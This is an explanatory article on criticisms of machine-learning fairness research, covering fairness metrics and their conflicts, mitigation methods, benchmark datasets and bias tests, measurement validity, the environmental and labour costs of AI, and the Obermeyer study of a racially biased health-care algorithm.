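# Criticisms of machine-learning fairness research: environmental costs, the validity of fairness measures, and research values

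## What fairness research does and the terms its critics use

Fairness research in machine learning, often shortened to fair-ML, is the branch of computer science that defines, measures and reduces unfairness in machine-learning systems by computational means. A machine-learning system learns patterns from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Lenders, employers, courts and welfare agencies use such systems to help make decisions about people, and the examples often reflect past discrimination. In *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, Buyl and De Bie (2022) describe a university that trains a scoring system on its own past admission decisions. If administrators consistently undervalued women, the system will probably undervalue them too.

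Researchers published little on making classifiers (systems that sort cases into categories) fairer until about 2017. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on the subject. Fewer than ten came from each year between 2009 and 2016, while 20 came from 2017 and 46 from 2018.

Most of this literature concerns group fairness, which compares averages across groups such as men and women. Individual fairness instead requires a system to treat two people alike if they are alike in the respects that matter for the task. This sounds closer to the ordinary idea of fairness, but group averages are much easier to compute. Individual fairness needs an unbiased test of which people are alike, and Buyl and De Bie point out that anyone who had such a test could build the fair classifier directly from it.

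### From a prediction task to a fairness score

A typical study starts with a prediction task, such as whether a loan applicant will repay, and a protected attribute, a trait such as race, gender or age that is a suspect basis for unequal treatment. The researchers choose a fairness metric, a formula meant to quantify unfairness in the model's decisions about different groups. They train an ordinary model and compute the gap between the groups. Then they apply a bias mitigation method, an algorithm that changes the training data, the training process or the outputs to improve the metric, and report the new gap and accuracy. *FairRF* (2026), for example, tests a search procedure guided by accuracy and one fairness metric, running it 20 times on popular datasets and comparing it with existing methods.

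Three metrics turn up constantly. Write $Y=1$ for a person who really is qualified, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a person whom the system selects, and $G$ for the person's group. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two rivals that take qualification into account. Equal opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of selection in both groups, which is to say equal true positive rates:

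$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=1)$$

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified people, so that false positive rates match as well:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Real systems almost never meet such an equation exactly, so researchers report how far off they are. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, gives the two usual measures for demographic parity, which are the difference between the highest and lowest group selection rates and the ratio of the lowest to the highest.

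Suppose an employer's system screens 100 applicants from each of two groups, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 30 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 0 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 0.50 | 30/100 = 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 45/60 = 0.75 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 5/40 = 0.125 | 0/60 = 0 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 90 |

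These 200 decisions meet one fairness criterion and fail two others. Equal opportunity holds because a qualified applicant has a 75% chance of selection in either group. Demographic parity fails because the groups' selection rates differ by 0.20. The ratio between the rates is 0.6, well under the 0.8 that auditors of hiring tools commonly look for. Equalised odds also fails, because an unqualified applicant has a one in eight chance of selection in group A and no chance in group B.

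A better model would not remove the conflict. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate $t$ and the same false positive rate $f$. Group A's selection rate is then $0.6t + 0.4f$ and group B's is $0.4t + 0.6f$. These are equal only if $t = f$, which would give qualified and unqualified people the same chance of selection and make the screening pointless. Buyl and De Bie state the general result that when groups differ in how often the positive outcome occurs, demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only in trivial cases.

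Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. It lets an employer pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. It also forbids a perfect predictor whenever qualification rates differ between groups, so in the example an employer could not select exactly the 60 and 40 who are qualified. Equalised odds always permits the perfect predictor. However, equalised odds and equal opportunity depend on accurate records of who was qualified, and any error in those records passes into the metric. All three metrics use only the joint statistics of group, outcome and decision. Hardt and colleagues proved that no test of this kind can distinguish between certain situations that produce the same statistics, even though people might judge them quite differently.

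### Closing the gap

Hort and colleagues sort mitigation methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods (123 of the 341 publications) change the training data, in-processing methods (212) change the training process, and post-processing methods (56) adjust a trained model. The counts overlap because 70 publications combine stages.

Reweighing is a simple pre-processing method that gives each training example a weight. The weight is the number of examples with the same group and outcome that one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. If the 200 applicants above were training data, one would expect 50 qualified members of group B, but there are 40, so each gets a weight of 1.25. Each qualified member of group A gets a weight of about 0.83. After weighting, qualified applicants make up half of each group's total weight.

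In-processing can be as simple as adding a penalty. Training ordinarily adjusts a model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and the loss reflects prediction errors alone. A regularisation method adds a term for unfairness,

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{fairness gap}$$

where the researcher sets $\lambda$ to fix how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

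Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method takes the finished decisions and flips some of them at random, with different probabilities for each group. In the example, the most accurate way to reach equalised odds is to leave group A alone, accept each rejected applicant from group B with probability 1/8, and turn away each selected one with probability 1/24. On average, group B then has 30 qualified and 7.5 unqualified people selected, which gives the same rates as group A, 0.75 and 0.125. Overall accuracy drops from 85% to 81.25%. The result is slightly uncomfortable because, on average, no additional qualified person from group B gets in, and the gap closes because unqualified people now get in from group B as well as group A. Hardt and colleagues would reply that the employer is now worse off for predicting badly for group A and so has a reason to collect better information.

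### The datasets and the bias tests

Few researchers can access bank or court records, so most test their methods on a fairness benchmark, a fixed public dataset with a scoring rule. Three tabular datasets dominate, each with a row for every person and a column for every type of fact recorded about them. Adult comes from the 1994 US census and describes nearly 50,000 people by 14 attributes; the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. According to the chapter *Datasets* in the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Adult is popular largely because it is one of the few public datasets that record gender and race. German Credit is much smaller, with 1,000 customers whom a bank classed as good or bad credit risks.

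The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The tool combines criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of delinquency into a score from one to ten. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica built the dataset by matching the scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Buyl and De Bie describe the dispute that followed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool gave high risk scores to Black defendants far more often than to white defendants, which violates equalised odds. The tool's defenders answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Mathematicians and computer scientists then proved that a score cannot in general have both properties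 when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Researchers have continued to use these datasets despite their age. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews methods that pursue individual and group fairness together, and its table of selected works includes methods from 2023 and 2024 that their developers tested on Adult, German Credit or COMPAS.

Language models, which produce or interpret text, need a different kind of fairness benchmark, called a bias test, which is made of questions, sentences or decision tasks. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) expands 325 hand-written templates into 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine kinds of social bias in the United States, including age, religion, disability and race. Two further sets cover combinations such as race and gender.

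One BBQ item describes a book club with two organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22, and asks who was forgetful. The choices are the older person, the younger person and some version of "unknown". With only this context, "unknown" is correct, and a model that picks the 78-year-old is relying on a stereotype. A longer version adds that the older organiser greeted everyone eagerly while the younger one hung back, unable to remember some names. The correct answer is then the 22-year-old, and the item tests whether the stereotype overrides the text. Each item also comes with the reverse question, who was not forgetful, to catch models that prefer one label whatever the question. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. Those models are long out of date, but the format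 is still used, and *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) adapts it to Filipino.

WinoBias, presented by Zhao, Wang and colleagues in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), tests whether a system can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" was overwhelmed with clients. The pronoun refers to the physician in both sentences, but a biased system will identify the physician more easily when the pronoun is "he". The corpus has 3,160 hand-written sentences, according to *The Knowref Coreference Corpus* (2018), and covers 40 occupations, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022). The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested scored on average 21.1 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others in F1, a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 100.

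### What it means for a measure to be valid

Much of the critics' vocabulary comes from psychology and the social sciences. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it into fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct, such as socioeconomic status, risk of reoffending or fairness itself, is something that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns a construct into a measurement. Income is one operationalisation of socioeconomic status, but a crude one, because a wealthy artist with a small income would score too low.

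Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, too large a jump to reflect a real change in teaching. With text-generating systems, the worry is often that results change with the wording of the prompt. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) gives this prompt sensitivity as its example of a threat to reliability.

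Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to capture. A measurement can be consistent and still lack it. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but the police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people, so a score could predict arrests well but crimes badly. Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and that assessing it takes several kinds of evidence. A measure has content validity if it covers the whole of the construct. It has convergent validity if it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing, as two tests of gender bias should agree on which model is worse. It has discriminant validity if it does not track things it should be unrelated to. It has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to construct it, which for a fairness metric means what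 happens to people once an institution uses the system. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies a similar scheme to benchmarks for large language models.

Papers do not always use these terms the same way. The "Construct Validity" passage in *FairRF* deals mostly with random variation between runs, which it addresses by repeating each experiment 20 times and adding statistical tests. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this is evidence of reliability, but repetition cannot show whether the metric captures fairness.

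External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for people, places, times and uses other than those studied. A mitigation method that works on American income data from 1994 may not work on a lender's current applicants. *Making Intelligence* (2022), a comparison of IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, argues that no benchmark can correspond equally well to everything in the outside world, so a benchmark's designers make a value judgement when they decide which outside conditions to check.

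The term "functional validity" has no agreed usage. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of "functionality" and find none satisfactory. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is incomplete because the vendor may have promised too little to solve the problem. Meeting stakeholders' expectations is so broad that it includes most of AI ethics. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, use "validity" to mean that a system does what it purports to do. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), a US government text on AI accountability, uses "claim validation" for checking whether a system performs as claimed. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), on how software agents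 choose their tools, gives "functionally valid" a different meaning, applying it to a tool whose interface supports the required operation. In what follows, functional validity means whether a system or a measure does the job claimed for it.

A system can pass a fairness metric and still not work. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of AI hiring tools focus on the four-fifths rule, which requires the ratio of selection rates between groups to be at least 0.8, and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the tool's predictions. A tool that picked names at random would do well on such an audit. Coston and colleagues conclude more generally that validity is a prerequisite for fairness, because it is very hard to tell whether a system treats people fairly if nobody knows what it predicts.

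### The criticisms and the defence

Critics, many of whom work in the field, make three complaints. The first is that fairness research has material costs, meaning the energy, water, minerals, hardware and human labour that computation uses, and that researchers seldom count them. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* found only one study that systematically weighed even computing time against fairness and accuracy. A more common complaint is that the metrics lack validity, so that a smaller gap on a benchmark need not mean less unfairness elsewhere. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, writes that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". The third complaint concerns research values, the qualities a field treats as making research good. If reviewers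 reward novelty, accuracy and generality, benefit to the people affected may count for little, and the field may never discuss whether that is right. Weinberg (2022), surveying critiques from philosophy, law, feminist studies and other disciplines outside computing, begins by asking how researchers come to define "fairness".

Defenders of technical work accept much of this criticism. Buyl and De Bie list eight limitations that they think better algorithms cannot remove, but they still consider the work worth doing. Large records of consequential decisions let researchers detect bias with more statistical power than was previously possible, and the human decision-makers whom a fairer system might replace have biases too. Anyone with the data can also check a formula, including people who think it is the wrong one.

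## The case that fairness research should count its environmental and material costs

Fairness researchers aim to protect people whom automated decisions would otherwise disadvantage. Their methods, and the large models they increasingly study, run on computers that use electricity, water and mined minerals. Poorly paid workers label much of the data. Critics say these burdens often fall on people who are already disadvantaged. If so, a study that reports a smaller gap between groups but omits these burdens gives an incomplete account of fairness.

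The parts of this argument come from two literatures, one on the ethics of AI and one on its environmental footprint, which overlap surprisingly little. No single work sets them out in quite this order.

### How the argument developed

The environmental literature began to grow quickly in 2019, when Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions of developing language models. Their best-known figure, 626,155 pounds (about 284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, is for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many candidate designs to find a good one. Writers often misattribute it to the training of a single model, BERT, as Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues (2025) do in *Bridging the Gap*. The difference matters for fairness research because much of its computing also goes into trying things out.

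Two years later, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the people harmed by the environmental effects of large language models are not the ones who benefit from them. They pointed to the Maldives, which the sea is likely to cover by 2100, and to Sudan, where floods had hit 800,000 people. They asked whether it was fair for these people to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English-language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

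In *Bridging the Gap*, Luccioni and colleagues treat that paper as a rare exception. They look at principles, research practice and regulation, and conclude that audits of bias mostly ignore the environment while carbon studies mostly ignore inequality and power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of AI ethics guidelines, had already found sustainability underrepresented in them. Luccioni and colleagues want researchers to evaluate models on ethical and environmental criteria together and to publish both kinds of cost. However, they argue from selected examples and do not count how often papers treat the subjects separately.

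Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, searched one large database in March 2024 and closely read 92 papers on AI's environmental impact. Of these, 57 name no specific ethical issue beyond the impact itself, and 11 bring in justice, fairness or equity. Three consider not building a system as an option. Only one, by Hessenthaler and colleagues, discusses a conflict between environmental impact and fairness. These counts may understate how much current work addresses such issues, because the review excluded preprints and the field has grown quickly since. The same search returned 761 documents in March 2024 and 2,144 in September 2025. The closest equivalent from the fairness side is *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, which found only one study of computing time.

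### Fairness testing as a target

In *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?*, Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) make this argument about fairness testing itself. One of their themes is data colonialism, in which powerful companies, mostly in rich countries, take data and labour from poorer ones on terms that recall colonial extraction. They point out that companies outsource much data cleaning and content moderation to workers in the Global South who have insecure jobs and few protections. If these workers have no say in the data they prepare, fairness tests depend on an unequal arrangement and may also miss what the workers know.

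They also worry about people who reject a system altogether. A community that objects to language models because of their energy use has little reason to help test one for bias, so nobody may look for the biases that affect that community. Its members may still be subject to a system they reject, for instance if their city adopts a predictive policing tool.

Barcomb and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not measure wages or energy. Their point about labour also applies much more to some fairness research than to the rest. Researchers who study mitigation using Adult, German Credit or COMPAS hire no data workers, since they reuse datasets that were built from existing records. The point is stronger for language models, whose developers rely on people to label text and screen out harmful material.

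Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, draw on environmental justice, the movement and academic field concerned with communities that suffer pollution and other environmental harm. They argue that algorithm auditors rely on quantitative definitions of fairness and so define the system too narrowly. Under their approach, an audit of a hiring tool would cover applicants, but also the place where the computing happens, the people and ecosystems there, and the power relations between them and the company. They recommend that auditors consider more kinds of evidence and open up their results, that people who are harmed have a real way to get redress, and that each assessment start from a particular place. Their framework of qualitative questions can reveal a neglected harm, but an auditor who finds a smaller selection gap and higher water use would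 still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

### Who bears the burden

The claim that the burden falls on disadvantaged people is the hardest part of the argument to document. *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Lehuedé, 2024) describes two cases in Chile, using interviews, workshops and protest material. In Cerrillos, a working-class part of Santiago, residents learned from the environmental report for a planned Google data centre that it would use 169 litres of water per second (about 14.6 million litres a day at a constant rate) in an area facing drought. In the Atacama Desert, Indigenous Lickan Antay communities were resisting lithium mining, which also uses a lot of water.

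In both cases, digital industries make demands on the water of people with little power. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the Google figure was for planned rather than measured use, and Lehuedé acknowledges that electric vehicles account for most lithium demand and that AI was not a central term in either campaign.

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites a study in which 54% of technology-critical materials came from Indigenous or peasant territory and 62% from drought-prone zones. Those materials also go into many products other than AI hardware, so the percentages don't isolate AI's effect. The paper also cites an estimate that AI will add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. The world produced 62 million tonnes from all sources in 2022 alone.

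Researchers have rarely studied directly who bears the environmental and material burdens of AI. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, reviewed 1,291 studies, of which 768 dealt with human well-being. Only about 1% of those covered the social effects of producing and running the computing, such as insecure data work, mining and the siting of data centres. The claim that these burdens fall unequally is plausible, and local cases support it, but nobody can yet quantify it well.

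Some computer scientists treat the unequal environmental impact of AI as a technical problem. In a paper that Kudina and colleagues review, Li and colleagues propose moving AI workloads between data centres to reduce the environmental impact on the worst-affected region. In effect, they apply a fairness criterion to regions, whereas a typical study applies one to people, such as loan applicants.

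### Which costs researchers measure

Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *From Cradle to Cloud*, reviewed 61 works from 2019 to 2025 on AI's environmental footprint and recorded which stages of a system's life each one analysed. A work could count towards several stages. The table below gives their stages and counts, with an added last column that applies their scheme to the fairness methods described earlier.

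| Life-cycle stage | Works (of 61) | Fairness work at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | 20 | A share of the machines used |
| Infrastructure construction | 25 | A share of the data centre |
| Dataset creation and preprocessing | 5 | Collecting group labels, writing bias tests, reweighing |
| Experimentation | 8 | Comparing mitigation methods and settings |
| Training | 31 | In-processing methods |
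| Post-training adaptation | 0 | Debiasing a finished language model by further training |
| Deployment and inference (running the model) | 36 | Running bias tests, adjusting decisions |
| End of life | 8 | A share of the discarded hardware |

Much fairness work falls in the rows with the smallest counts. Experimentation is easy to overlook because a paper reports its results and not its attempts. For example, a study that compares ten mitigation methods on three datasets, at five settings each, with 20 repetitions, would train 3,000 models and report a page of averages. With tabular data, each of those models is tiny. With large language models, the same practice takes a lot of computing, and Lambert and Luccioni cite reports that experiments can use as much computing as the final training run, or more.

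None of the works gives figures for post-training adaptation, so they don't show whether its environmental impact is high. Researchers often say that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, uses a small fraction of the resources needed for the original training. Lambert and Luccioni reply that many organisations fine-tune the same popular models, so the total could still be large. Neither side has figures for that total. Fewer than 20% of the works report water use, and most use rough averages to convert electricity use into carbon emissions.

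### The cost of the method and the cost of the model

Almost all the critics' numbers describe large AI systems or the data centres that house them. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 405 billion parameters, took an estimated 21.5 gigawatt-hours for the processors alone. A researcher who downloads the finished model and runs a bias test on it adds very little to that total, and one who reweights the rows of the Adult dataset does not use a large model at all. The critics show that large AI systems use a lot of energy, but not that fairness methods do. Whether they do has to be judged from the few direct measurements of the methods' energy use.

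Barcomb and colleagues raise the concern that attempts to improve AI systems create a veneer of respectability while changing little, and they compare this with criticisms of carbon markets. If a good fairness score leads a company to deploy a large model it would otherwise not have deployed, then fairness research shares responsibility for the electricity and water the model uses. But they give no evidence that fairness scores have this effect. Fairness research could also reduce resource use, for example when an audit persuades a city to drop a system. Testing the claim would require comparing what institutions decide with and without a fairness assessment.

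The word "incomplete" also fits some papers better than others. A fairness metric compares how a system treats the people it makes decisions about, and those who live beside a lithium mine are usually different people. A paper that claims only to have narrowed a gap in loan approvals can ignore the mine without making that claim incomplete. The criticism is much fairer when a paper or company says its system is good for disadvantaged people in general. On this reading, the critics are making a fairly modest request, that researchers either count environmental and material costs or make narrower claims.

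It is also unclear why the duty should fall on fairness research in particular. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford discuss a similar objection about AI as a whole, that nobody demands a special account of the electricity used for television or microwave popcorn. They answer that AI already does real environmental damage and that society can and should judge some uses more necessary than others. By that standard, work that protects people from discrimination should rank fairly high. The only reason to single out fairness researchers is that they already claim to care about whom a technology harms, which makes their silence about environmental damage harder to defend.

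### Rebound effects

A common reply to environmental worries is that computing keeps getting more efficient. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford answer with the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. The idea goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal by making it worth burning for more purposes. The arithmetic is simple:

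$$\text{total energy} = \text{energy per task} \times \text{number of tasks}$$

When energy per task falls by half, total energy use still rises if people carry out more than twice as many tasks. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both improved efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy noticeably more when the price drops. Indirect rebounds are harder to trace. For example, someone may spend the money or time they save through AI on flights.

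Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation is more efficient. Google's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, which the company attributed mainly to data centres. Efficiency and total use rose together, but these figures cannot show that one caused the other, because demand for AI might have grown sharply anyway. Google has since reported that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a year, a figure that appears in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026). It would take more than 33 times as many such prompts, or much longer ones, to cancel that gain.

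Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give a more specific example, the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were far cheaper to train and run than rival models. DeepSeek's success helped to popularise reasoning models, which generate long stretches of intermediate text before they answer. A typical answer of 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) may need about 800 more tokens of reasoning, which leaves no saving per answer even if each token takes 90% less to produce.

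Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford concede that predictions of runaway growth during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because forecasters underestimated how much more efficient data centres would become. They argue that AI need not follow the same path.

Whether more efficient methods reduce the total energy used in fairness work depends on how many more runs people do as a result. A firm that audits its hiring tool once a year because a regulator insists will not audit it more often when audits get cheaper. Researchers with a fixed computing budget probably will run more experiments, so a method that halves the energy per run may save no energy overall. A project's total energy use is therefore more useful to report than energy per run alone, which doesn't reflect the extra experiments.

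### Access to computing

If counting costs leads to limits on computing, those limits may hurt the researchers whom the critics most want to include. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe a "double penalty" for poorer countries, which lack both large computers and the clean electricity to run them. Almost none of the world's 500 fastest known supercomputers are in Africa. Researchers at institutions in low- and middle-income countries are badly underrepresented at the three leading machine-learning conferences, and the imbalance has worsened in recent years.

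Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that training Llama 3.1 would emit about 750 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on Sweden's electricity grid and 14,737 tonnes on India's. Under a uniform carbon limit, a laboratory in India could therefore do about a twentieth of the computing that one in Sweden could. Having no limits also shuts people out, because reviewers come to expect experiments that only rich institutions can afford. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues still support environmental accounting. They propose performance measures that take resources into account, advance registration of large experiments, a cap on the AI industry's carbon emissions, and wider access to computing for countries that have little.

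Requiring researchers to report energy use is a much lighter demand than limiting it. Free tools such as CodeCarbon and CarbonTracker estimate energy use while an experiment runs, but reconstructing it afterwards is difficult. *Bridging the Gap* reports that two researchers wrote to over 500 authors of AI papers for the details they needed to estimate emissions and got 95 replies. For fairness papers, kilowatt-hours would be a better unit than tonnes of carbon because they do not penalise a laboratory for a carbon-intensive national grid. A laboratory with old hardware would still look wasteful beside one with the latest processors, which is a good reason for reviewers to treat the figure as information about a study and not as a mark against it.

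## The case that fairness measures often do not measure fairness

Whether a fairness study is worth its energy and labour depends on the good it does, and researchers usually cite a smaller gap on a fairness metric as evidence of that good. To examine what such a gap measures, Jacobs and Wallach borrow measurement modelling, the method social scientists use to infer unobservable constructs from observable facts. They argue that many of the harms fairness researchers study come from mistakes in this inference, before anyone computes a metric.

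### How a measurement goes wrong

A measurement model is a statistical model that links a construct to observable facts. Height is observable, but even measuring height involves assumptions. Suppose someone measures the same person many times. Each reading is

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in reading $n$. The average of many readings approaches $h$ if the errors average out to zero. With a good ruler they do. On dating websites they don't, because people overstate their height, and Jacobs and Wallach cite a study in which men did so more often than women and by a larger amount.

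Errors like these distort comparisons between groups. If the average errors for groups A and B are $b_A$ and $b_B$, then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (b_A - b_B)$$

Collecting more data does not shrink the last term. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a gap in rearrest rates will partly reflect that difference in policing, however many defendants the dataset covers.

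To measure a construct such as socioeconomic status, a researcher must also assume how it relates to recorded facts. Using income as a stand-in assumes that status is income, or at least follows it in some fixed way. The income figure can also be wrong. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system added up a claimant's wages over a month that started on the date they applied. Human Rights Watch described how someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month and so lose benefit money. The developers could have caught this by checking whether a different start date changed the result.

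### Seven components of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components, and each can expose a different kind of mistake. The table gives one example for each component. The examples about faces and child welfare come from Coston and colleagues, and the rest come from Jacobs and Wallach.

| Component | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A tool that claims to predict criminality from photographs of faces fails immediately. |
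| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Metrics that compare rates between groups leave out justice, including any remedy for past wrongs. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A US teacher got a low effectiveness score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track other constructs only as closely as it should? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would have gone wrong. |
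| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | A child-welfare score for the risk of removal from home also picked out children at higher risk of a hospital visit for injury. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | Income mostly supports the view that people of lower status have worse health, but wealthy students with low incomes are an exception. |
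| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A scoring system consistently rated teachers lower at schools with more non-white pupils, and many districts use such scores in decisions about jobs. |

Passing some of these checks is only weak evidence that a measure is valid. COMPAS, the reoffending tool, draws on several criminological theories, so its scores probably look plausible. Coston and colleagues treat this kind of plausibility, called face validity, as a test that can only count against a measure. COMPAS scores probably also agree with those of other tools that treat arrests as crimes, but this agreement is little evidence of validity because all the tools make the same mistake.

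Consequential validity is the most debatable of the seven. Jacobs and Wallach mention a kitchen designer who sets the worktop by a person's standing height, which makes it useless to someone in a wheelchair. The height measurement may be accurate, so the problem seems to be how the designer used it. Jacobs and Wallach reply, following the psychologist Samuel Messick, that measurements also shape how people understand the construct. When a district rates teachers by their pupils' test results, for example, schools may come to treat good teaching as whatever raises those results.

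### Disagreements about what fairness is

Fairness is also a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested" because it has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. They cite the philosopher Richard Arneson, who describes four conceptions of equal opportunity. A metric that compares groups might capture at most one or two of them.

The main example is the dispute over COMPAS, in which journalists objected that false alarms were more common for Black defendants and the tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Both can be right. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in group A reoffend and 30 of 100 in group B. A tool flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 30 people in B, of whom 18 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it catches 60% of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who do not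 reoffend (40%) and only 12 of the 70 in B (17%).

More data would not show which of these facts matters more. Someone who wants a score to mean the same thing for everyone will accept this tool, but someone who thinks innocent people should face the same risk of a false alarm will not. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides hold different views of fairness and that the mathematics makes this hard to see for the people with most at stake, such as defendants. They say the same about individual and group fairness, which differ over how much one person's experience should count. Early papers on individual fairness mostly took it for granted that there was a way to decide which people are alike. One proposed a measure of similarity "as agreed upon by society", and another assumed that researchers could accurately infer a person's true quality from the data.

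This diagnosis is persuasive, but it does not cover the whole dispute. Both sides relied on arrest records, and whether those records exaggerate offending by Black defendants is a factual question that people with different values could investigate together. The argument also undermines the metrics less than one might expect, because Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers only to state which conception of fairness they are measuring, not to agree on one first. A researcher who reports equal false positive rates has made a claim that others can check, and the problem arises only when the researcher calls the model fair in the paper's abstract.

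### The health-care algorithm

The best-documented failure of validity in this literature concerns an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later outcomes of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

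The algorithm did not use race. Its developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, assuming that the patients who would cost the most needed the most care. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients. The likely reasons include obstacles to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients.

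In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the cost target lacked content validity because costs reflect access to care as well as health. The scores also lacked predictive validity, since Black and white patients with the same score were not equally ill. Jacobs and Wallach also see a failure of discriminant validity, noting that only 18% of the patients the algorithm identified were Black. That figure is misleading by itself because the algorithm selected Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample, at a higher rate than white patients. Their share was low only relative to how ill they were.

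Ordinary fairness checks would therefore have missed the problem or even indicated bias in the opposite direction. The figures imply that white patients were selected at about 0.63 times the rate of Black patients, so an auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the algorithm disadvantaged white patients. A calibration check against costs would have found almost no difference between the groups. In the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

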